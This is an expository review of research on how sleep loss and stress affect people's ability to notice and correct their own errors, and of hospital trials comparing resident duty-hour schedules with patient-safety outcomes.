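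That last finding is less clear-cut than the pooled result from 2021, which covered only a handful of experiments. Most of the 82 studies were small and tested healthy young adults, so they are weak evidence of how older or more practised people respond. There is some evidence that practice matters. In *Acute Sleep Deprivation Impairs Motor Inhibition in Table Tennis Athletes*, a 2022 study, sleep loss shrank the ERN in the comparison group but not in the athletes. But the athletes' ERN was smaller to begin with, so this may not mean training protected them.

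### Correcting errors

Whether people correct their mistakes is a more practical measure than a brain recording, and it gives some indication of awareness because people generally have to notice an error before they can correct it. The 2021 review includes two experiments on error correction by Hsieh and colleagues, each with 16 people tested after about 24 hours awake. In both, participants had to respond to a central symbol and ignore the symbols beside it.

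In the first experiment, from 2007, sleep-deprived people corrected a smaller share of their errors, but only when the surrounding symbols conflicted with the central one. They were no slower to make the corrections. In the second, from 2009, they corrected fewer errors and took longer to do so. Neither result shows for certain that they noticed fewer errors, because a tired person may see a mistake and not bother to fix it, or not manage to in time. A nurse who enters the wrong dose and doesn't correct it endangers the patient whether or not the nurse noticed the error.

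The 2007 experiment also shows why the Pe is an unreliable substitute for observing behavior. Sleep-deprived people corrected fewer errors, but their Pe was not significantly smaller, so a researcher who looked only at the Pe would have concluded that sleep loss had not impaired how they handled errors.

In the 2009 experiment, people responded faster and more accurately after errors they had corrected than after errors they had left uncorrected, and this difference was particularly clear after sleep loss. Correcting an error may help people do better on the next response, but people may also be more likely to correct errors when they are more alert and would have done well on the next response anyway.

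### Using the evidence after an error

In the cases discussed so far, people had to find their own mistakes. In many jobs, other signs reveal them, such as an alarm, a colleague's objection or a patient getting worse. These signs help only if the tired person then changes what they are doing.

Paul Whitney, John Hinson and colleagues tested this in *Feedback Blunting* (2015). They brought 26 healthy adults into a laboratory for six days and nights and randomly chose 13 to stay awake for 62 hours. Everyone did a decision task at the start, after the two sleepless (or normal) nights, and after two nights of recovery sleep.

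In the task, participants saw numbers on a screen and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each. Some were "go" numbers, which called for a response, and the rest were "no go" numbers. Participants had to learn which were which by winning or losing pretend money. Then, without warning, the researchers swapped the two sets.

Rested people noticed within 8 to 16 numbers that the correct responses had changed, according to Ferguson in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, an article from the researchers' university. The sleep-deprived people had almost no success even after 40. They kept losing money for responses that had been right a few minutes earlier, although the result appeared every time. These volunteers had no stake in which numbers were "go", unlike people who sometimes dismiss evidence of a mistake because they are attached to their answer.

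The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises slightly when people sweat in response to something that matters to them. Sleep-deprived people's skin reacted less to the feedback. The researchers called this "feedback blunting" and suggested that tired people may register an error but be less affected by it, either because they respond to it less emotionally or because they fail to connect it with the choice that caused it. The skin measurements support the first explanation more directly. Neither the measurements nor the losses show whether people knew at the time that the rule had changed.

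The researchers found that lapses of attention could not account for the trouble sleepless people had with the swap, although sleepless people did have more lapses. In a later experiment, researchers hid some of the numbers or some of the feedback from rested people, to imitate what someone misses when her attention lapses. None of the versions they tried reproduced the pattern seen in sleepless people.

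A second weakness of the 2015 experiment is that sleepless people also had difficulty learning the original rule, so they may have failed after the swap for reasons unrelated to flexibility. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (Lim, Bennett and Drummond, 2025) describes a follow-up that found the same blunting after 30.5 hours awake, on a task that demanded less of memory. Its researchers concluded that incomplete learning was not the only cause. The follow-up had only 19 participants, 11 of them sleepless, so the two experiments together tested 24 sleepless people.

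### When people know that the rule has changed

Tired people seem to cope much better with a change in the rules if someone tells them about it. In *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation to Changing Conditions*, Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017) tested 49 people, 34 of them after 31.5 hours awake. People saw pairs of letters, one letter at a time, and pressed the left button if an X followed an A and the right button for any other pair. After 160 pairs, the researchers told them to press left only when a Y followed a B. The table gives the share of pairs for which people pressed left after this change.

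| Pair | Correct button | Pressed left: sleepless | Pressed left: rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| B then Y (the new target) | Left | 85% | 95% |
| A then X (the old target) | Right | 11% | 1% |
| A then Y | Right | 16% | 4% |
| B then X | Right | 23% | 20% |

The sleep-deprived people followed the new rule most of the time, but they still gave the old response to the old target about one time in nine, which rested people almost never did. Part of this difficulty existed before the rule changed. Under the original rule, sleep-deprived people wrongly pressed left for 17% of the pairs in which an X followed a B, compared with 2% for rested people.

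After 30.5 hours awake, people struggled with a change they had to discover themselves, but after 31.5 hours they mostly managed one that the researchers had announced. The two tasks differed in other ways, so the announcement may not explain the whole gap. Still, it would be sensible to tell a tired colleague exactly what has changed and what to do now, rather than rely on her to work it out from a string of bad results. Her work may also need checking for a while, because she can understand the new instruction and still slip back into the old habit.

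Van Dongen, one of the researchers on the 2015 experiment, overstated the effect of sleep loss when he told Ferguson that a sleep-deprived person's brain "simply can't process feedback". *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, a 2025 review, covers 17 studies of how well people adapt after sleep loss. Eight found that people adapted worse, six found no decline, two found some improvement, and the other compared teenagers of different weights. The experiments used various tasks, many of which may have required less learning from feedback than the swapped numbers did.

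Short nights also appear to affect people differently from two days without sleep. Lim and colleagues had 36 people spend one week with nine hours in bed each night and another with five, in random order. At the end of each week, people chose 150 times between two islands on a screen. One island paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, with a 10% chance on each turn that these rates would swap. The researchers told people about the swaps in advance but did not say when they happened. After the five-hour nights, people picked the better island about as often as after the nine-hour nights.

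The researchers then fitted mathematical models to the choices to see how people were learning. In the model that fitted best, a person gives each island a value and updates it after every visit:

New value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The outcome is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The learning rate lies between 0 and 1, and a higher rate gives the latest result more weight. Rewards and disappointments have separate learning rates, which were 0.86 and 0.84 in rested people. A rested person who valued an island at 0.5 would therefore raise this to 0.93 after one reward or cut it to 0.08 after one disappointment.

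After the short nights, the learning rate for rewards rose still further, so people chased the last reward more. This is a poor strategy when even the better island gives no reward 30% of the time. The learning rate for disappointments did not clearly change, so people were not ignoring bad news. They also chose a little more randomly, though this result only just met the researchers' standard of evidence.

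*Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?* (Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 people after two nights with four hours in bed. Lim and colleagues report that a similar model did show weaker learning from negative results in this earlier experiment, with no change for positive ones. They suggest that the two findings may be more alike than they seem, because rewards gained influence relative to losses in both experiments. They also point out that the odds never changed in the earlier task. Once people had found the better option, they had good reason to stick with it despite an occasional loss.

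## Stress, cortisol and knowing when one is right

Sleep-deprived people usually perform worse, which makes it hard to tell whether their self-monitoring has suffered separately. Stress studies have mostly used tasks on which stressed and unstressed people do about equally well. Several small experiments suggest that cortisol makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even when it doesn't change how often they are right or how confident they feel on average. The best evidence comes from men who took cortisol in a capsule. Experiments that put people under stress have given more mixed results.

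### People with a strong cortisol response

Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, gave 120 Chilean students a standard stress test, a speech and mental arithmetic before a stern panel. The researchers then measured the cortisol in the students' saliva and randomly selected nine students each from the top quarter, the bottom quarter and the middle of the range.

These 27 students came back a year later for a test of self-monitoring. Two displays of six striped patches flashed one after the other, each for a fifth of a second. One patch in one of the displays had a stronger contrast than the rest, and the student had to say which display it was in. She then marked her confidence on a line from "guess" to "absolutely certain", which the researchers scored from 50% to 100%. Each student did this 320 times, with the contrast adjusted beforehand so that the task was about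 equally hard for everyone. Halfway through, the experimenter came in and told the student that there was a problem with her responses.

The groups did not differ in accuracy, which averaged 83%, or in confidence, which averaged 84%. By these overall figures, the students knew very well how they were doing. The researchers measured sensitivity with a score that can be read as the chance that a student was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Someone with no insight into which of their answers were right would score 50%.

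| Cortisol group | Average cortisol after the stress test (nmol/l) | Chance of being surer of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.5 | 78% |
| Medium | 7.3 | 73% |
| High | 10.7 | 68% |

To see what ten percentage points could mean, suppose a colleague can recheck 20 of every 100 answers and picks those the student felt least sure about. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, the colleague would find eight or nine of a typical student's 17 errors in the low group, but only about six in the high group. Rechecking 20 answers at random would find three or four.

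The researchers grouped students by their cortisol after a stressful talk and did not randomly assign them to be stressed or calm. Students with high cortisol tended to have less insight a year later, but the study can't show that stress caused this, because some lasting difference between the students could explain both the high cortisol and the lower insight.

Reyes and colleagues favour stress as the explanation. They point out that the groups had similar scores for anxiety as a personality trait, though with nine people per group they could easily have missed a difference in personality. They also note that the high group's cortisol was already raised when they arrived for the first session, as if coming to a laboratory was stressful for them. The high group's heart rate also varied more during the first half of the later test, which the researchers took as a sign of stress. However,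 they did not measure cortisol on the day of that test, and anxiety rose by a similar amount in all three groups.

The same research group found a similar pattern in *Biological Stress Reactivity and Introspective Sensitivity* (2020), this time with a week between the stress test and the later task. Another 27 undergraduates searched for an L or an X among a set of Ts. After each search, they estimated how many letters they had scanned, how long they had taken and how likely they were to be right. The 15 students whose cortisol had risen clearly in the stress test were as fast and accurate as the other 12, but they were worse at all three kinds of estimate. This suggests the weakness extends beyond confidence ratings. But the researchers again sorted people by their cortisol response, so this study can't show that the response caused the worse estimates either.

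### Cortisol without the feeling of stress

Giving a stressful talk raises cortisol, but it also distracts people with thoughts about how badly it went. Either could impair self-monitoring. To separate the two effects, Reyes and others gave people cortisol without the stressful experience, as reported in *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* (2020).

Of 46 men, 22 took a capsule of 20 mg of hydrocortisone (synthetic cortisol) and 24 took a placebo. About half an hour later, when the hormone should have been near its peak, they began 300 rounds of the striped-patch task. The contrast now changed between rounds to keep everyone close to 71% correct. The men did not know which capsule they had taken, and the two groups reported similar levels of anxiety throughout.

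The men on hydrocortisone had lower metacognitive efficiency, but their average confidence was no different. Because the researchers chose who received the hormone, this is much better evidence of causation than the comparisons between students with high and low cortisol. The result also means that a person's self-monitoring could get worse without her feeling stressed, so she might have no reason to be more careful.

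The researchers divided the task into five blocks, and efficiency was lower in the hydrocortisone group only in the first three. This is puzzling because these men's cortisol was still well above that of the placebo group in the last two. The researchers suggest that cortisol has a second, slower effect on the brain, which begins about an hour after a dose and may improve the control of thought. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested separately.

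Chance may also explain some of the differences between blocks. Each block had only 60 answers, and Rahnev found that efficiency scores based on 50 answers are very unreliable for individuals. In the second block, the men on hydrocortisone were also briefly better at the task itself, which lowers efficiency unless sensitivity improves too. The researchers adjusted for this statistically and still found an effect, but an independent repetition with more people would be useful. It should include women, whom the researchers left out because oral contraceptives can change how the body handles cortisol.

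### Before and after a stressful test

The capsule supplied only one part of the stress response. People under real stress also release adrenaline and noradrenaline, and they usually know they are stressed. In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) tested 27 people before and after a procedure that combined all of these. For 12 minutes, participants alternated between holding a hand in ice water and doing mental arithmetic while an assessor told them to go faster.

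The test of self-monitoring was a memory task. Participants studied pairs of pictures, took a ten-minute break, and then judged whether individual pictures were old or new, rating their confidence from 1 to 3. They did this at home during the week before the stressful procedure and again, with different pictures, just after it.

Average metacognitive efficiency was about the same before the stress (0.63) and after it (0.65), as was average confidence (2.63 and 2.64). Memory didn't get worse. But the study was small, and a sizeable loss of efficiency remains plausible. Participants also gave the highest confidence rating most of the time, which left little room to detect a change. All but one of them were women, and the task tested memory rather than vision, so the result doesn't directly contradict the hydrocortisone experiment.

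The researchers combined people's ratings of how stressful, painful and unpleasant the procedure was into one score. People with higher scores did have lower efficiency afterwards. When the researchers analysed the three ratings separately, only unpleasantness was clearly associated with lower efficiency, although one might expect stress to matter most.

This analysis used efficiency after the stress, not the change from before, so the people who found the procedure most unpleasant may have had less insight all along. It therefore doesn't show that stress impairs self-monitoring only in people who react strongly to it. The study also had no comparison group that repeated the memory test without the ice water, so practice could have improved people's scores the second time and hidden some harm from the stress.

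Smith and colleagues also looked for lasting effects of severe stress. They compared 36 people who had troubling, unwanted memories of a stressful or traumatic event with 44 people who had no mental health problems. Efficiency was 0.80 in the first group and 0.83 in the second, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference.

### Whether stress changes confidence

Average confidence did not change in the hydrocortisone experiment or the ice-water study, and it did not differ between the students with high and low cortisol. These studies therefore show no consistent shift in confidence that a supervisor could correct for, as a hospital could if it knew its doctors became ten points overconfident in emergencies and subtracted ten points from the confidence they reported.

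Studies that did find a change differ on its direction. In *Stress, Uncertainty and Decision Confidence*, Heereman and Walla (2011) stressed people with excessive mental demands while they predicted uncertain outcomes. Stress raised people's confidence in their most and least certain predictions when they knew the odds only partly. When they knew the odds completely, it lowered their confidence in predictions of medium certainty and left the others unchanged. This pattern is too complicated to expect the same result on another task.

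In *Acute stress impairs visual narrative comprehension in younger but not older adults*, Varkentin, Brich and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment and randomly assigned people to a stressful task or an easy one. The stressful task was about six minutes of problems under time pressure, with discouraging feedback. Everyone then saw 24 picture stories with the middle panel missing, judged whether a new picture filled the gap, and rated their confidence.

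Among 203 younger adults, mostly students, accuracy was 95% without stress and 92% with it. The researchers also reported that stress lowered this group's confidence, but their score combined confidence with accuracy. Right answers earned 7 to 12 points, with more points for greater confidence, and wrong answers earned 1 to 6, with fewer points for greater confidence. The average score was 10.87 without stress and 10.64 with it.

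The lower accuracy could account for this whole difference. Suppose that right answers averaged 11.3 points and wrong answers 3 points in both groups. The three-percentage-point drop in accuracy would then lower the average score by about 0.25, slightly more than the observed 0.23. Even without accounting for accuracy, the researchers found the data almost equally likely with and without an effect of stress on the score.

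Stress had no detectable effect on accuracy or the confidence score in 212 adults aged 60 to 85. The researchers suggest that long experience of how events unfold protects older people's understanding of stories. However, they gave the older group easier problems at the start and more time to respond. The older group's confidence score is also hard to interpret because it averaged about 6.7, although they got 84% of the stories right. On the scale described, that average would mean they were barely confident even in their right answers, so the researchers may have coded the two groups' ratings differently.

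### When stressed people run out of time

Stress can also affect the decisions themselves. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, tested 42 people, mostly students, on two days. On one day they took a stressful speech and arithmetic test, and on the other an easy version with nobody judging them. Half had the stressful day first.

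Participants then solved 72 problems like packing a bag. They saw eight items, each with a value and a weight, and had up to 40 seconds to decide whether any combination reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Unlike many decisions in life, these have a definite right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The researchers could also measure how hard each problem was:

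Difficulty measure = |target value − best achievable value| ÷ total value of all items

A smaller figure means a harder problem. Suppose the eight items are worth $200 in total and the best combination that fits is worth $150. A target of $130 gives a figure of 0.1, and the problem is easy because many combinations may reach the target. A target of $144 gives 0.03, and a person may have to search a long time for a combination that works. People solved about 90% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones.

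The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol had clearly risen under stress. A cortisol rise one standard deviation larger went with accuracy 1.7 percentage points lower, on both easy and hard problems. It also went with a slightly higher chance of using all 40 seconds. The drop in accuracy was 4.5 points when people ran out of time, but only 0.7 points when they finished early, and the smaller drop could have been due to chance.

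Doroc and colleagues noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not registered their plans in advance, so it still needs to be tested. People also tend to run out of time on the problems they find hardest, so running out of time may not have caused the extra errors. People who ran out of time were more likely to answer that no combination existed when their cortisol was higher. Perhaps they had searched less effectively and took their failure to find a solution as evidence that there wasn't one.

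The participants rated how difficult each problem was, but not how confident they were in their answers, so the experiment doesn't test self-monitoring. It does suggest that running out of time is a warning sign. Even if a person can't tell which of her answers are wrong, she and her colleagues can easily see which ones she gave as time ran out, and check those first.

### The prefrontal explanation

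Stress is usually thought to affect self-monitoring through the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that helps people plan, control their attention and hold information in mind. Cortisol and noradrenaline act on this area. Under threat, they are thought to reduce activity in the parts that direct attention according to a person's goals, which leaves more resources for watching the surroundings and reacting quickly. Other research links parts of the same region to how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Reyes and colleagues therefore expected stress to impair judgements about one's own answers more than simple judgements about striped patches.

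The researchers also considered a rival explanation, that stressed people brood and this distracts them from judging their answers. The hydrocortisone experiment suggests that brooding does not fully explain the effect, since the men who took the hormone reported no extra anxiety. But they were asked about anxiety only at intervals, so the researchers could not rule out every difference in what the men were thinking about.

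Researchers have tested parts of the prefrontal explanation separately, but the experiments on stress and confidence described here did not record brain activity. In a brain-imaging study, *Stress disrupts human hippocampal-prefrontal function during prospective spatial navigation*, Brown, Gagnon and Wagner (2020) found that stress disrupted the function of the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while people planned routes. In another imaging study, *Stress Impairs Episodic Retrieval by Disrupting Hippocampal and Cortical Mechanisms of Remembering*, Gagnon, Waskom and colleagues (2019) traced poorer recall under stress to related changes. A direct test would be to scan people while they rate their confidence under stress, and check whether those with the largest prefrontal changes also lose the most insight.

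It is also unclear whether stress affects self-monitoring in particular or everything that relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex. Choosing between two displays of striped patches requires little planning or memory, so the researchers would not have seen it if stress had impaired those abilities too.

Experiments with drugs that block noradrenaline have made this part of the explanation less certain. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017) gave people 40 mg of propranolol, which blocks some effects of noradrenaline and adrenaline. Compared with people given a placebo, they were no more accurate at judging moving dots, but their confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. This fits the idea that noradrenaline released under stress impairs self-monitoring.

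Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, tried to repeat this finding with 30 people, who each took propranolol and a placebo on different days. Instead, the drug appeared to lower metacognitive efficiency. The researchers' model put the probability of a decrease at 81%, which is too low to establish harm but doesn't support a benefit. The two experiments used different visual tasks and different measures of self-monitoring, which may explain part of the disagreement. For now, people who have to make decisions under pressure have no good reason to take propranolol in the hope of judging those decisions better.

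### From students to trained people

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or other healthy young adults, and they judged patches, letters or pictures that meant nothing to them. A surgeon or an air traffic controller has made thousands of decisions like those she faces at work each day, often under pressure, and has seen the results of many of them. She may find such decisions less stressful than a student would. She may also have learned which kinds of case she tends to get wrong, which could help her even if cortisol weakens her sense of whether a particular answer is right.

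In *Different profiles of decision making and physiology under varying levels of stress*, Gamble, Vettel and colleagues (2018) examined how military personnel made decisions and how their bodies responded under stress. To learn whether trained people under stress still know when they are right, researchers would also need to ask how confident they are in each decision and compare their answers with the outcomes. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply in the simulators that pilots and surgical teams already train in.

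The stress in these experiments was also short and mild. The speech test, the ice water and the online problems each took about six to twenty minutes, and a bad result had little or no consequence for the participants. In an emergency, a person may be under stress for hours and know that a mistake could kill someone. The effect of hydrocortisone disappeared within about an hour and a half of the dose, while cortisol was still high, so even the direction of the effect over a long emergency is hard to predict.

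## Long shifts in hospitals and cockpits

Sleep loss impairs trained doctors as well as student volunteers. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety*, a 2014 article, describes an analysis of 60 studies in which residents (doctors still training in a specialty) and other people took many kinds of tests after less than 30 hours awake. The residents' performance fell by about 1.5 standard deviations, enough to put the average tired resident below roughly 93% of rested ones. Performance fell even more among people who were not doctors.

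Few researchers have asked doctors or pilots at work how well they were doing and then checked their answers. There is much more evidence on what professionals believe about fatigue in general, and on what happens to patients when hospitals change doctors' hours. Beliefs about fatigue differ a lot between professions. The hospital trials have had conflicting results, perhaps because some hospitals shortened shifts without adding enough doctors to share the work.

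### What surgeons and pilots believe

In the best-known survey, *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (2000), Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich collected answers from 1,033 staff in operating theatres and intensive care units and from over 30,000 airline pilots. One item read, "Even when fatigued, I perform effectively during critical times."

| Group | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Consultant (senior) surgeons | 70% |
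| All medical staff | 60% |
| Consultant anaesthetists | 47% |
| Pilots | 26% |

Captains and junior pilots gave similar answers about working through fatigue, so seniority alone doesn't make people think they can do it. Seventy per cent of medical staff agreed that they made decisions as well in medical emergencies as in routine situations. One in three intensive care staff did not acknowledge making any errors.

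Sexton and colleagues go a little too far when they describe agreement with the fatigue item as denying the effects of fatigue. A surgeon can believe that she operates worse when tired but still effectively, and she may be right. The item also covers only critical times, when an emergency might make her more alert for a while.

The samples also have weaknesses. The researchers surveyed operating-theatre staff at only 12 hospitals and left out two of them because too few types of staff had answered or the answers were otherwise unrepresentative. On average, 45% of pilots returned the questionnaire. The researchers called their hospital data preliminary, but the gap of 44 percentage points between surgeons and pilots is too large for differences in wording to explain, since both groups answered nearly the same item.

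Training probably explains part of the gap. Airlines teach crews to treat fatigue and stress as causes of error and to question one another, in courses known as crew resource management. A pilot who has taken several of these courses knows what she is supposed to think about fatigue, so her answer doesn't show that she can tell when she is impaired. The belief may still be useful. Sexton and colleagues report that tired pilots who accept their limits tell the rest of the crew, ask to be monitored, and hand over some of their tasks.

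Later surveys suggest that many doctors do accept that fatigue affects them. In *Self-reported surgeon health behaviours*, a 2021 survey of surgeons in the UK and Ireland, 95 people reported how often fatigue kept them from performing surgical tasks optimally in a typical week. Only 14% answered "never", while 66% said "once in a while" and 20% said at least half of the time. About 74% rated their daily work as very good or excellent when not on call, compared with 42% when on call. Admitting that one is sometimes below one's best is easier than admitting that one is ineffective, so these results do not show that surgeons have become more realistic since 2000.

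In *Resident duty hours in Canada* (2014), over 82% of residents surveyed said that excessive hours had affected their ability to give safe, high-quality care. A residents' association that wanted shorter shifts ran the survey, and residents who shared its view may have been more willing to answer.

A doctor's general beliefs about fatigue are a poor guide to whether she can judge her own state on a given morning. Persico and colleagues tested emergency doctors and found impaired thinking after a 24-hour shift but not after a 14-hour night shift. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a review by Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), reports that the doctors' ratings of their own fatigue and attention did not correlate significantly with their test scores. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of their decline, but it suggests that a hospital could not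 find its most impaired doctors by asking who felt most tired.

### Fewer errors in two Boston units

In 2002 and 2003, researchers at a Boston hospital tested whether shorter shifts would reduce serious errors by interns (first-year residents). *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports the results. Twenty interns each worked three weeks on the traditional schedule in one intensive care unit and three weeks on a new schedule in another. The schedules were randomly assigned to the units.

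On the traditional schedule, three interns covered the unit, and every other shift lasted 24 hours or more. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and no scheduled shift lasted longer than about 16 hours. Doctors hired as observers followed the interns day and night for 5,888 hours, and nurses searched the patients' records. Two other doctors, who didn't know which schedule an intern had been on, decided whether each incident was a serious error, meaning that it harmed the patient or could easily have done so.

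| Serious errors by interns, per 1,000 patient-days | Traditional schedule | Shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136.0 | 100.1 |
| Caught before reaching the patient | 70.3 | 55.0 |
| Reached the patient, no detectable harm | 44.8 | 28.6 |
| Harmed the patient | 20.9 | 16.5 |

Interns made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule than on the new one. The biggest relative difference was in diagnosis, where they made 24 serious errors on the traditional schedule and three on the new one. The difference in harmful errors could easily have been due to chance. The trial was far too small to settle that question, with only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference.

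A companion paper, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Weekly Work Hours on Sleep and Attentional Failures* (Lockley, Cronin and colleagues, 2004), supports the view that fatigue was the cause. Each week on the new schedule, the same interns worked 19.5 fewer hours and slept 5.8 hours more. Electrodes near their eyes recorded the slow rolling movements that appear when an awake person starts to drift off. At night, these movements were more than twice as common on the traditional schedule as on the new one.

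The trial did not test whether interns knew when they were wrong. Of their serious errors, 52% were caught before reaching the patient on the traditional schedule and 55% on the new one, but these figures don't separate errors the intern noticed from errors a colleague noticed. In one case, an intern calculated that a patient with heart failure had taken in only 20 ml more fluid than they had lost over 24 hours and, apparently seeing no reason to doubt the result, reported that the patient was stable. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and asked for another check, and the senior resident found that the true figure was 2,000 ml.

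The trial itself has two limitations. The observers knew each intern's schedule, which could have influenced what they noticed, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not know it. The trial also took place in two ten-bed units of a single hospital, which had added a fourth intern for the new schedule.

### More errors in six children's units

Some of the same researchers ran a much larger trial, ROSTERS, between 2013 and 2017 and got the opposite result. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020), in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, compared two schedules in six US intensive care units for children. One schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more, and the other limited shifts to 16 hours. Each unit used both schedules in random order, for eight months each after a four-month adjustment period. The residents were in at least their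 second year.

On the shorter shifts, residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the longer ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the units and periods, the error rate was 53% higher with shorter shifts.

On the shorter shifts, the residents slept nearly four hours more a week and did better on tests of attention, but each had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. In the Boston trial, the extra intern had kept the daily workload about the same.

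Results also varied between hospitals. Errors fell by about three quarters at one, stayed about the same at two, and rose at the other three, almost sixfold in the worst case. Before the change, residents had the most patients at the three hospitals where errors rose and the fewest at the one where errors fell. Workload is therefore the most plausible explanation.

It isn't proved, however. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per resident, shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. When they divided the workload figures into four bands, the reduction was 26%, and with three bands shorter shifts appeared to increase errors by 32%. Because the estimate changes direction with the number of bands, we can't use it to determine what would have happened if workload had stayed the same. The researchers described these results as exploratory.

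Errors also seem to have risen among staff whose schedules did not change. Across the units, serious errors by all staff rose from 131.5 to 181.3 per 1,000 patient-days. Subtracting the residents' errors leaves roughly 52 under the old schedule and 84 under the new one. Overstretched residents may have made everyone else's work harder, or the observers, who again knew the schedule, may have recorded more errors of every kind under the new one. In Boston, errors that didn't involve interns hardly changed.

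### What the trials measured and how much sleep doctors gained

Shorter shifts mean that doctors hand over their patients more often, and details can get lost each time. Handovers increased at all six hospitals in ROSTERS, yet errors rose at only three of them. Handovers also increased in Boston, where the night intern often didn't know important details about patients the day intern had admitted. Many staff there thought communication had got worse, but interns still made fewer serious errors. Poor handovers may have added to the problems at some hospitals, but the number of handovers doesn't explain why the two trials had different results.

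The way the researchers counted errors does not explain the difference between the Boston trial and ROSTERS either. In *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, a review from October 2025, Lark, Airhart and colleagues suggest that differences in counting help explain the conflicting results, since some studies relied on residents' reports of their own errors. But both the Boston trial and ROSTERS used observers and patients' records. The reviewers who classified the incidents agreed with each other less often in ROSTERS, which makes its figures noisier but would not by itself produce a large overall rise in errors.

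Self-reports are a bigger problem when studies compare tired doctors with rested ones. If fatigue makes people miss more of their own errors, as some laboratory experiments suggest, the most tired doctors will leave more errors out of their reports. They may also be less likely to report the errors and hazards they do notice. *Healthcare workers’ sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*, a 2025 overview of earlier reviews, cites one that linked fatigue to less frequent reporting of safety events. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a doctor who believes long shifts cause mistakes may remember more of them after a long shift.

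Two national trials avoided this problem by counting deaths and other outcomes in hospital and insurance records. First-year residents in the US had been limited to 16-hour shifts since 2011. The trials tested a different change, letting some training programmes drop this limit as long as residents still averaged no more than 80 hours a week.

The FIRST trial, published in 2016, covered 119 surgical programmes, according to Lark and colleagues. Deaths or serious complications followed 9.1% of operations in the programmes with flexible hours and 9.0% in the others. *Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reports on the iCOMPARE trial, which also randomly assigned programmes to flexible or standard hours, using 63 internal-medicine programmes in the 2015–2016 academic year. The share of patients who died within 30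 days went from 12.6% the year before to 12.5% in the flexible programmes, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the programmes that kept the limit.

Both were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new policy is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers choose in advance. In iCOMPARE the margin was one percentage point, and the flexible programmes stayed within it. Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called this margin unreasonable because it would allow the death rate to rise from 12.5% to 13.5%.

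A rough calculation supports their objection. Suppose that medical errors cause a quarter of these deaths, which is probably a large overestimate. That would be about 3.1 deaths per 100 patients, so one extra death per 100 would mean about a third more fatal errors. If errors cause a tenth of the deaths, the same increase would mean 80% more fatal errors. The trial is good evidence that dropping the limit didn't cause a disaster, but it can't rule out a substantial rise in fatal errors. Deaths fell slightly more in the programmes that kept the limit, though the difference could have been due to chance.

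The two policies also made little difference to how much interns slept. *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety* describes a study of sleep and alertness in which 398 interns at 12 of the iCOMPARE programmes wore wrist monitors for 14 days. Basner and colleagues found that interns averaged 7.03 hours of sleep a day with the limit and 6.85 without it, a difference of 11 minutes, according to JournalFeed's summary for doctors, *Resident Schedule Perfection?*. FIRST may have had a similar weakness, since Lark and colleagues report that its surgical residents used the extra flexibility only once or twice a month.

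| Trial | Extra sleep per week with shorter shifts | Change in workload | Result with shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2004 | 5.8 hours | Extra intern kept it about level | Fewer serious errors |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | 3.8 hours | From 6.7 to 8.8 patients per resident | More serious errors |
| iCOMPARE, 2019 | About 1.3 hours | Not a fixed part of the trial | No clear difference in deaths |

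Sleep gains therefore help explain why iCOMPARE found so little difference, and workload is the most likely reason the ROSTERS result was in the opposite direction. Together, the trials suggest that more sleep helps if a hospital has enough staff, but that giving each doctor many more patients can cancel the benefit.

In the iCOMPARE sleep study, interns without the 16-hour shift limit rated themselves about as alert in the morning as interns with it. Their ratings met the trial's standard for being no worse, but their scores on a short reaction-time test did not. These results are consistent with people underestimating the effects of lost sleep, but failing to meet the standard doesn't prove that the interns were slower. The study also compared group averages and didn't check whether each intern's rating matched her own reaction times.

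### What the reviews can add

In the largest recent review, Daitch and colleagues gathered 108 studies of shorter shifts, of which only eight were randomised trials. When they pooled studies that limited shifts to 16 hours or less, the odds of a patient dying within 30 days were 16% lower. But the randomised evidence on deaths showed no significant benefit, and its estimate was very slightly towards more deaths.

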